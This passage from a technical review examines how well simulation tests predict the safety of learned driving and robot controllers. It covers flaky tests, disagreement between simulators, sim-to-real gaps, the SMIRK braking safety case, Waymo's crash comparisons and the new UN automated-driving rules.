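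Open-loop tests are most useful for rejecting weak planners and comparing versions of one design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites Waymo research in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across families. There is no good substitute for closed-loop runs when comparing two strong planners of different designs. Results from shorter closed-loop runs are easier to predict. In *NAVSIM*'s experiments, agreement with closed-loop results rose when the closed-loop run lasted 4 s instead of 15 s. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

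### What recordings contain and what they leave out

The main argument for replay is that the scenes are real, such as double-parked cars in Boston and crowded casino entrances in Las Vegas. In NAVSIM's first version, the camera images are real as well. The test also takes little enough computation to run on large samples, and a planner without randomness gets the same score every time. Closed-loop tests with rendered images are far slower. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports cutting the time per step in AlpaSim from 1,150 ms to 463 ms for a large driving model. At ten steps per simulated second, a 20-second scene would take almost four minutes at the slower speed.

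Even a large sample of ordinary driving contains few emergencies. If a certain kind of emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, there is only a 12% chance that nuPlan's 1,282 hours include one. NAVSIM makes emergencies rarer still by filtering out every scene in which the human driver hit a road user, left the road or came too close to a collision. Some of these scenes are labelling errors, but the filter also removes any real near misses. NeuroNCAP addresses this gap by inserting cars, but the tester has to decide what kinds of danger to include.

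The other weakness is that the recorded traffic does not react to the tested car. Suppose the tested car and a car 20 m behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. The tested car brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian whom the human driver in the recording had judged to be safe. The replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits the tested car after 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which such collisions caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

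A benchmark that counts these rear-end collisions penalises a planner for being more careful than the human driver. NAVSIM ignores them, so a planner that brakes hard for no reason loses some points for progress and perhaps comfort, but none for the crash it might have caused. Simulated traffic that reacts to the planner avoids the choice between counting and ignoring these collisions, but it can hide the same danger by braking promptly.

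## Repeating a test in another simulator or on hardware

Most results so far come from running each test in a single simulator, often only once. A failure found this way may disappear when someone runs the test again, moves it to a different simulator or tries it on a physical machine. Researchers have studied all three changes, mostly with cars.

Repeated runs in the same environment have to come first, because they affect the comparisons with another simulator and with hardware. Suppose a car fails a test in 30% of runs, both in a simulator and on a real track. If each environment gets only one run, the two verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the simulator matches the track's failure rate exactly.

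### The same test, run twice

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing about it has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is in five driving set-ups, three in CARLA and two in BeamNG. They generated random tests and ran each one several times. The share of tests that both passed and failed ranged from 1% to 74%, and exceeded 6% for at least one requirement in four of the five set-ups. Between 4% and 68% of tests showed notable variation in the underlying score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle.

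In one CARLA test, the car comes up behind a bicycle and avoids it in one run but hits it in another. In a different test, the car drives normally in one run, but in a later one it leaves the road, enters a car park and crashes into a building. An engineer could throw out the car park run as absurd, but the bicycle test is harder to deal with because both of its runs look realistic.

CARLA was less flaky than BeamNG overall, but the lowest rate of flaky tests came from the SBFT competition's simple lane-keeping test in BeamNG, so the task seems to matter as well as the simulator. The driving software also matters, since within CARLA, Pylot (which combines several networks with a conventional controller) gave considerably fewer flaky tests than the end-to-end model TransFuser.

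*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics computation, image rendering and concurrency as causes of flaky test results. With concurrency, several programs run at once and may finish in a different order each time, so a camera image can reach the driving software one step late. If a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes one 0.05 s step later, it goes 0.75 m further before it slows down, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

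The problem has persisted since the early studies. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) attributes CARLA's result to bugs and the rendering engine. That explanation would fit MetaDrive's result, since its cameras are much simpler.

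A common response to flaky tests is to discard them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and removed them from its dataset. This makes the remaining results repeatable, but it is poor practice in safety testing. A verdict flips most easily when the car is close to the limit, so discarding flaky tests tends to remove near misses.

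Reporting how often each test fails would be better, although this takes many runs. If a test fails 10% of the time, two runs give the same verdict 82% of the time, so a single repeat usually won't reveal that the test is flaky. An engineer who makes a useless repair and reruns the test once has a 90% chance of seeing it pass, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. Amini and colleagues tried to avoid repeated runs by training classifiers to recognise flaky tests from one run. In three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%, where 100% would mean no missed flaky tests and no false alarms.

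Flakiness also distorts comparisons between search tools. When Amini and colleagues ran every random test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once. Part of that increase is automatic, because each test has more chances to fail. A tool that repeats its tests can therefore find more failures than one that doesn't, even if it is no better at choosing tests.

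### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a pedestrian-detection system called PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver but does not brake. Every test has one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. Five numbers describe each test: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

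Borg and colleagues used a search algorithm to find dangerous tests, running it 40 times in each simulator for 150 minutes at a time. This gave 400 tests per simulator. They counted a safety violation when PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car came within 1 m of them or within 0.5 s of a collision. The totals were almost the same, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. They then ran each set of tests in the other simulator.

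| Tests found in | Rerun in | Violations that recurred | Safe tests that became violations | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 | 38 of 171 | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 | 0 of 164 | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The agreement on the PreScan tests is hardly better than chance. If each simulator had produced as many violations as it did, but in randomly chosen tests, the two would have agreed on about 47% of the tests. The agreement on the Pro-SiVIC tests is very good, so a team that had only repeated Pro-SiVIC tests in PreScan would have concluded that the simulators are almost interchangeable.

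The difference comes more from how the car and pedestrian move than from the camera images. Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. It is less clear why violations fail to recur mainly in one direction. A search favours tests that happen to fail in the simulator it uses, so some failures should be lost when the tests are repeated in another, but this applies to both simulators.

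Some of the disagreement may come from the connection between PeVi and the simulator. Pro-SiVIC sends its data as messages, and PeVi missed about a fifth of them. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that this removed the effect of the missed messages, but it would also have hidden any flakiness.

An engineer would look for different faults depending on which simulator they used. Borg and colleagues used decision trees to find the conditions that best predict a violation. In PreScan, the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and walking speed. The only finding common to both simulators was that PeVi failed every test in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

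DistDistances carried over between simulators better than times to collision. When the Pro-SiVIC tests ran in PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area changed by at most 1 m in 87% of cases, but the smallest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 s in 49% of cases. The changes in time are partly an artefact, because PeVi records 4 s when its sensor has not detected anyone, so detecting the pedestrian in only one simulator produces a large difference. Borg and colleagues recommend choosing test objectives that depend less on a simulator's internals.

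The software dates from 2018 and 2019, so the percentages may not apply to current versions. But the simulators gave different results even on an empty, straight road that the researchers had made as similar as possible in both. More complicated scenes would have more features that could differ between the simulators.

### Combining two simulators

A single simulator can give misleading results, so one remedy is to use two and trust the failures that appear in both. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) call such a pair "digital siblings" in *Two is Better Than One*. They paired BeamNG with Udacity, a simple driving simulator from an online education company, and tested three lane-keeping networks. Each network had two versions, one trained on ordinary simulator images and one on images altered to look like photographs.

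The method works as follows:

1. A search generates difficult roads in each simulator.
2. Each road also runs in the other simulator.
3. The software groups the roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curve, and computes the share of failures in each group.
4. It multiplies the two shares. If a group fails in half of the BeamNG runs and half of the Udacity runs, the combined value is 0.25. If it never fails in one of them, the combined value is zero.

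Biagiola and colleagues then checked whether the combined values predicted failures of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. The "real" failures in the study came from a third simulator, Donkey Car, which models that car, rather than from the car itself.

The siblings predicted these failures better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. Over all six, the siblings averaged a score of 0.60, BeamNG 0.58 and Udacity 0.50, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A team that already knew BeamNG was the better choice would therefore gain very little from adding Udacity. The best reason to use the method is probably to avoid the risk of picking Udacity alone when a team doesn't know which simulator is better.

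Biagiola and colleagues describe the multiplication as conservative, meaning that it raises few false alarms. This approach makes sense if physical tests are expensive and the aim is to choose a few that will probably fail. It is unsuitable for supporting a claim that a car is safe, because it discards failures that only one simulator reveals. For that purpose, a failure in either simulator should count until someone has explained it.

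### Why agreeing simulators can both be wrong

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a later study of the same idea, predicts that tests on which simulators agree will be more reliable and less flaky. This is reasonable for random variation and faults peculiar to one simulator, but agreement does not help with errors that the simulators share.

Suppose a lane-keeping controller would fail on 100 real roads, and each of two simulators reveals 60 of these failures. If the simulators miss failures independently, together they will miss about 16 of the 100 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100). But if the 40 missed failures are caused by low sun, which neither simulator models, together they will miss all 40. Their results will also match perfectly, as would those of a third simulator that doesn't model low sun.

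Simulators can share errors because they use the same components. Udacity and Isaac Sim both use the physics engine PhysX, so their agreement about how a wheel slips would be weaker evidence than it seems. The test can also be too narrow. The five numbers in Borg and colleagues' tests don't allow for a pedestrian who stops halfway across, so no simulator running those tests could reveal how PeVi handles one.

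Making a comparison between simulators fair tends to make them more alike. Biagiola and colleagues gave all their simulators the same flat green landscape and road markings, and trained each network on images from all three simulators, including the one whose failures they wanted to predict. This removes irrelevant differences, but it probably also makes the simulators' results match each other more closely than they would match a real car's.

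Disagreement between two simulators is more informative than agreement, because if the same test consistently passes in one and fails in the other, at least one of them must be wrong.

### A model car on a real track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a physical car at up to 5 km/h around an 11 m track and compared its driving with driving on a copy of the track in the Donkey Car simulator. They tested the same three designs of lane-keeping network, which all completed 50 laps in both environments without leaving the road.

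To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They also added adversarial patterns calculated to push the steering to one side. The car was required to stay on the road, so leaving it was a safety violation, although a mild one because there were no other vehicles or people. The table sums the results for the three networks.

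| Change to the images | Laps per environment | Completed without leaving the road, simulator | Completed without leaving the road, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corrupted images cause more failures on the physical car than in the simulator. This is true overall, but the difference comes entirely from blur and from changes in brightness and contrast. With the other three kinds of corruption, the physical car completed slightly more laps than the simulated one. The simulator greatly overestimated failures from adversarial patterns, perhaps because the noise in real images disrupts them. A single correction factor therefore could not convert the simulated failure rate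 into the physical one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained one copy of each network design on simulated images for the simulated car and another on real images for the physical car, so part of the gap may come from training. Second, they drove each lap only once per environment, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. Battery voltage, friction and brief changes in the light affect the physical car and could easily change the outcome of a borderline lap.

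Before altering any images, Stocco and colleagues also compared normal driving in the simulator and on the track. The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position on the road differed significantly. This is a problem for the digital siblings, because Biagiola and colleagues call the Donkey Car simulator faithful on the basis of its steering angles, while the failures they wanted to predict depend on the car's position.

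### Missed failures and false alarms

Stocco and colleagues report that "nearly 60%" of their results carry over from the simulator to the physical car. A result counts only if the test gets the same severity score in both, which depends on where the car left the road and whether it recovered. If only passing and failing count, their tables imply about 85% agreement. About 181 of the 285 tests failed in both environments, 61 passed in both, 25 failed only on the track and 18 failed only in the simulator. These counts are approximate because the tables differ slightly on the number of simulated passes with corrupted images (88 in one, 86 in another).

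Of the 86 tests that passed in the simulator, 25 (29%) failed on the track. An engineer needs this figure to decide whether to trust a simulated pass.

Failures were common in this study because the researchers were trying to cause them. A car that is nearly ready for use should fail rarely, which makes overall agreement almost meaningless. The next table shows an invented example with 1,000 tests, 20 of which fail on the track.

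| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Passes in the simulator | 15 | 970 | 985 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The simulator matches the physical result in 975 of the 1,000 tests, or 97.5%. But it misses 15 of the 20 physical failures, or 75%, and 10 of the 15 failures it predicts do not occur physically. Tests that pass in the simulator still fail physically about 1.5% of the time, compared with 2% for all tests. A simulator that passed every test would detect no failures, yet it would agree with the physical results 98% of the time.

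Missed failures are also the hardest part of the table to measure. To save money, a team may repeat only the simulated failures on the track. This fills in the first row, including the false alarms, but it can't find missed failures. To find those, the team would also have to repeat some of the simulated passes, and many of them if failures are rare. Even with all 20 failures in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the share the simulator missed runs from about 51% to 91%.

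Stocco and colleagues tried to choose which passes to repeat. They measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated lap by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much the steering command varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures and avoided 44 physical tests. They report 5% missed failures, which is 4 of all 86 passes, but those 4 are 16% of the 25 physical failures. The method still seems useful, since it finds most of the failures with about half of the tests.

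### From Isaac Sim to a physical robot

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in the Isaac Sim simulator to drive to a target around obstacles, using a laser scanner. They then tested it in a second simulator, Gazebo, and finally on a TurtleBot 4 Lite, a wheeled robot about 34 cm wide.

In the Gazebo simulator, the learned controllers did about as well among fixed obstacles as Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2 robots. When a box moved into the robot's path, a learned controller with a memory of earlier measurements avoided it consistently, while one without memory did worse.

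The physical robot drove four courses with fixed obstacles, ten times each. It reached the target in 10, 10, 8 and 7 runs, or 35 of 40. This is encouraging for a controller trained in simulation, but the failure rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 27% over all 40 runs. Even on a course where all ten runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

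These figures measure task success. Salimpour and colleagues don't report whether the robot hit something in the five unsuccessful runs or simply failed to arrive in time, a crucial difference for safety. They do report that the smallest distance the scanner measured to an obstacle on the hardest course was 25 cm, the same as the limit used in training. However, they derive this distance from the successful runs, which excludes the runs in which the robot was most likely to have come closer to an obstacle. They also describe the figures in their table as averages. If 25 cm is the average of the smallest distances in several runs, the robot must have come closer than that in some of them, unless the smallest distance was the same in every run.

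The study does not repeat matched tests in simulation and on the robot, so its results don't show how many failures the simulators missed or how many false alarms they raised. The physical obstacles were deliberately different from those in training, which is a good test of whether the controller can handle new surroundings but not of how accurate the simulators are.

The evidence that the controller transfers is weakest for avoiding people. Volunteers stepped in front of the robot and walked beside it to block its way. The study shows some of the resulting paths but gives no success rate or number of contacts. Salimpour and colleagues acknowledge that the controller had difficulty with moving obstacles outside its training conditions. After physical tests, they also adjusted how it samples the laser measurements because it had trouble with narrow moving obstacles. Some of these adjustments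 required further training, so the claim that the controller transfers without retraining applies better to fixed obstacles than to people.

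## Industrial case reports and records from operation

Companies rarely publish safety tests of their learned components in enough detail for an outsider to judge them, partly because they fear liability. The best-documented case is a braking system whose developers say it should not be used in a real car.

### SMIRK, an open safety case for emergency braking

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system from a Swedish research project with industry partners. Its developers wanted to produce a complete safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the argument and the test results. SMIRK shares its basic architecture with PeVi, the pedestrian detector from the previous section, but it brakes the car instead of warning the driver. Its developers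 tested it only in Pro-SiVIC, one of the two simulators in the PeVi study.

SMIRK works in four steps:

1. The radar software estimates the time to collision with an object ahead, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If this is below 4 s, the next step begins.
2. A neural network, YOLOv5, checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, so a large error in the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar object. Hand-written rules then reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
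4. If the object passes all these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The developers added the third step, which they call the safety cage, because SMIRK can miss a pedestrian or brake for something harmless, such as a traffic cone ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver can do nothing about an unexpected emergency stop. SMIRK's main requirement is therefore to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

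This requirement applies only under very easy conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The developers turned the requirement into numerical targets for the detector and tested it against them on images held out from training. The table shows four of these targets.

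| Target | Without the safety cage | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The developers conclude that SMIRK with the safety cage meets every target, but it fails the last one as they first wrote it. The original requirement was that at most 1% of sequences may have more than one miss, while the limit in the results table is 3%. Under the original limit, neither version of SMIRK meets all four targets. The version without the cage makes too many false detections, and the version with it misses pedestrians in too many sequences.

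The safety cage also affects male pedestrians far more than female ones. It raises misses from 54 to 2,600 for men but only from 74 to 87 for women, out of about 67,600 images of each. Each group probably consists of a single simulated figure, so the man's clothing may be the cause. Either way, the difference conflicts with another of SMIRK's requirements, to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

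The developers then tested the whole system in closed loop. They varied six factors, including the pedestrian's position and the car's speed. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid on a collision course. These are good results, but 23 out of 25 is not an estimate of the success rate on the road, because the developers chose the combinations for variety, without regard to how often each occurs there.

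The more severe of the two collisions looks odd because the car slows only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s, although the pedestrian starts running towards it from 20 m away. In the other collision, the pedestrian starts 15 m away, and the car slows from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact, which requires average braking of at least 3.7 m/s². With the same average braking, the car in the more severe collision would have lost almost 4 m/s in the last second before impact. A late radar warning or a slow build-up of brake pressure could explain the difference. The developers report no delay between the radar warning and the brake signal, but that measurement would not reveal a late warning.

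An outsider can repeat most of the work. The code, the trained detector and the test scenarios are in a public repository, and AI Sweden hosts the 185 GB of images. Repeating the closed-loop tests also requires a Pro-SiVIC licence. The industry partners did not want their names on anything that might imply liability, so in most cases a reader cannot tell which partner supplied which part of the evidence. The developers accept that this weakens the study.

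A more serious limit is that the training and test images came from the same simulator. The developers recorded them from a stationary car, using eight human figures and a few geometric shapes. Real roads also contain animals, shadows and plastic bags, so the lack of ghost braking in these tests is weak evidence that the system would avoid it in real driving.

### An open driving system on a test track

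The second driving case is an outside test of a complete driving system, Autoware.Universe, which is open-source and uses neural networks for perception. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. One part of the assessment checked 14 driving skills, and another measured how often the car crashed.

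Autoware showed six of the 14 skills and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. Liu and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver, which implies about three human crashes per million miles, close to the US rate for police-reported crashes. If the test also counted contacts too minor to be reported to the police, the true ratio would be lower, but probably still in the hundreds.

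Anyone can download Autoware, so other researchers can test the same software, although they would need their own track for the physical tests. Testing a commercial system is harder because its maker may not give outsiders access.

### Cases from manufacturing

Factory reports contain fewer numbers. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection cell at Silverline in which a UR 10e robot arm works close to human operators. The cell's software translates an AI model's predictions into robot commands, so a wrong prediction could cause a wrong movement.

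The cell has several layers of protection. The arm stays within the speed limits of ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has since incorporated. Floor markings separate human and robot zones, and operators receive training. A path planner checks for collisions and slows or reroutes the arm when something is in the way. A separate hardware safety circuit can stop all motion. The team also trained the AI model on more varied samples and added a monitor that flags low-confidence predictions before they become commands.

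This design is sensible because the speed limits and the emergency stop do not depend on the AI model being right. The monitor is less reassuring because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. A list of protective measures also doesn't show how often each one fails, and an outsider could not measure this without access to the cell.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes simulation tests of ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ANYbotics that inspects industrial sites. The researchers adapted two tools they had built for drones, including Surrealist, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate difficult simulated environments. ANYbotics engineers used the tools for six months and found failures in their navigation algorithms. Eight of the engineers answered a survey about the experience. The study is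 good evidence that engineers find this kind of search useful, but it does not show how often ANYmal fails at a customer's site. Rerunning the tests would require the company's navigation software.

PAL Robotics has published a ROS 2 simulation of its mobile robot, the TIAGo OMNI Base, which *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) cites. Other researchers can therefore at least try the same manoeuvres, even if a customer's warehouse layout remains private.

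Xin (2025), in *Formal verification of safety-critical systems with uncertainty for Industry 4.0 applications*, studied an industrial machine tool, a passenger lift and two robots that paint together. A data-driven fault detector estimates how reliable each sensor is. A probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of events in a model of the system, uses these estimates to predict failures more accurately. However, the learned component is the fault detector, which does not control the machine. Equally detailed reports on a learned controller that runs a chemical or thermal process in a working plant are hard to find.

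### How much of the research reaches the factory

Literature reviews suggest that learned control is still rare in factories. For *A Review of Applied Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (2026), Varela, Putnik and colleagues started with 4,263 database records from 2010 to 2025. They removed duplicates to leave 2,814 publications, read 386 in full and kept 172.

Conventional machine learning and deep learning are the most common methods in these 172 studies. They are used mainly to predict when machines need maintenance, inspect products and monitor processes. In most of these uses, a person or a conventional controller still decides what the machine does. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train the controllers in earlier sections, appears more often in scheduling and adaptive process control. Varela and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, language models and other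 newer methods remain mostly experimental or limited to decision support. They list safety and validation in real factories among the main gaps.

They describe this in words and do not count how many of the applications went into operation or how many were tested for safety. The figure of 172 refers to publications, so citing it as a number of deployments would be wrong. Deployments would be hard to count from publications anyway, because a company can run a system for years without publishing anything about it.

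Two other reviews focused on risk. In *Trustworthiness-Related Risks in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini searched the literature up to January 2023 and found that only 46 of 972 articles answered their questions. Most of the risks in these articles concern cyberattacks and faulty configuration. Very few articles examine the AI component or a system that includes a person. The test cases include the Tennessee Eastman process, a water treatment testbed and transport robots.

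*Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026) covers 95 papers up to October 2025. It concludes that industrial risk analysis lags behind the systems it is meant to assess, and that it is unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven systems. A factory could therefore complete a standard risk analysis and still overlook a failure caused by the training data.

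### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The most detailed public record of a learned system in operation comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in four steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require. These include every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, regardless of fault.
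2. It computes a human rate from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways.
3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
4. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police.

The table shows the results, with the number of crashes calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The 95% intervals are based on the assumptions that this number is Poisson-distributed and that the human rate is exact.

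| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

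These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may still be unfair. Correcting for unreported injuries has little effect on the result. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Crash rates depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the second figure. Using the first would make its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

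The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the driverless taxi. If a taxi brakes without reason and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. Waymo excludes such crashes because police data would not list an untouched human driver's car either. This makes the two rates consistent, but it could hide harm if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do.

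The insurance data are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

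Other researchers can check the figures because Waymo publishes its mileage and crash list and the regulator publishes the crash reports. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with Uber drivers. Ride-hailing drivers are arguably a better match for a taxi service than drivers in general, but public data on their crashes and mileage are scarce.

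*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rate per mile. This needs no mileage data, but it is easy to misread because a crash type can make up a larger share of crashes even when its rate is lower. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48% lower than the human rate, but these crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with only about 17% of those expected at the human rate. The share is high because other types have fallen even more, with injury crashes between vehicles at junctions down by 96%.

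### What the record does not cover

Waymo's record applies to the whole service, which includes detailed maps, hand-written software and staff who can advise a car remotely, so it cannot show how safe the neural networks would be on their own. It also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities it covers get little snow.

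The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for measuring the effect of replacing an average driver, but a sober and attentive driver would set a higher standard. Waymo says it cannot compute a comparable crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Waymo's cars have also driven too little for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. They had covered 437 million kilometres by June 2026, but the comparison would need roughly 750 million even with no deaths.

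The record is even less useful for judging a new software version. Waymo combines the results of all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a new version had twice the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 3.77.

Tested separately, the new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show, by the 3/n rule, that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. The fleet covered almost 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so this would take just under four weeks if every car ran the new version. To show that it is no worse than its predecessors, which had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, the new version would need some 271 million miles without one. That would take well over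 a year, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

Waymo decides whether a release is ready by evaluating it beforehand with a range of methods, and it presents the argument in a safety case. It does not use the crash record for this decision. Simulation therefore remains important even for a company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

### The missing record for factory robots

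There seems to be no comparable public record for factory robots with learned controllers. Creating one would require accident reports that state whether the controller was learned and, to calculate an accident rate, the number of hours these robots spend working near people. A fair comparison would also require the same figures for conventionally controlled robots doing similar work.

Companies could collect these data without much difficulty. A manufacturer with 100 robot cells, each running 4,000 hours a year, would accumulate 400,000 hours annually. If nobody were injured, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be 7.5 per million hours. Companies would get useful evidence much sooner by recording every time a robot came closer to a person than its rules allow, because this probably happens far more often than injuries.

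### What standards and regulators require of simulation

ISO 21448, one of several road-vehicle standards that affect simulation, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. For example, a detector may work as designed but miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat. SMIRK's developers applied the standard as a cycle in which they specified the function and its operating conditions, identified hazards, gathered test evidence in simulation, and changed the function when tests revealed a weakness.

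ISO 21448 addresses safety at the level of the whole vehicle system, so SMIRK's developers combined it with AMLAS, a method that specifies 34 documents and other items for a machine learning safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, provides guidance specifically on AI in road vehicles. ISO 34502 describes how to organise a safety evaluation around test scenarios, which can run in a simulator, on a track or on the road.

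The most important recent change is the first set of UN regulations on automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

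Reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said in late June that this would take about a month. The January date is more credible because it comes from a named official.

The rules require a manufacturer to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Waymo's benchmark includes incompetent drivers too, so a crash rate below the human average would not be enough to show compliance. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after release and report how they perform.

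Simulators and other test environments must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Earlier UN guidelines on validating automated driving assess a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. To show accuracy, a manufacturer has to compare simulated results with those from physical tests. The comparison should separately report failures that the simulation missed, since overall agreement can hide them.

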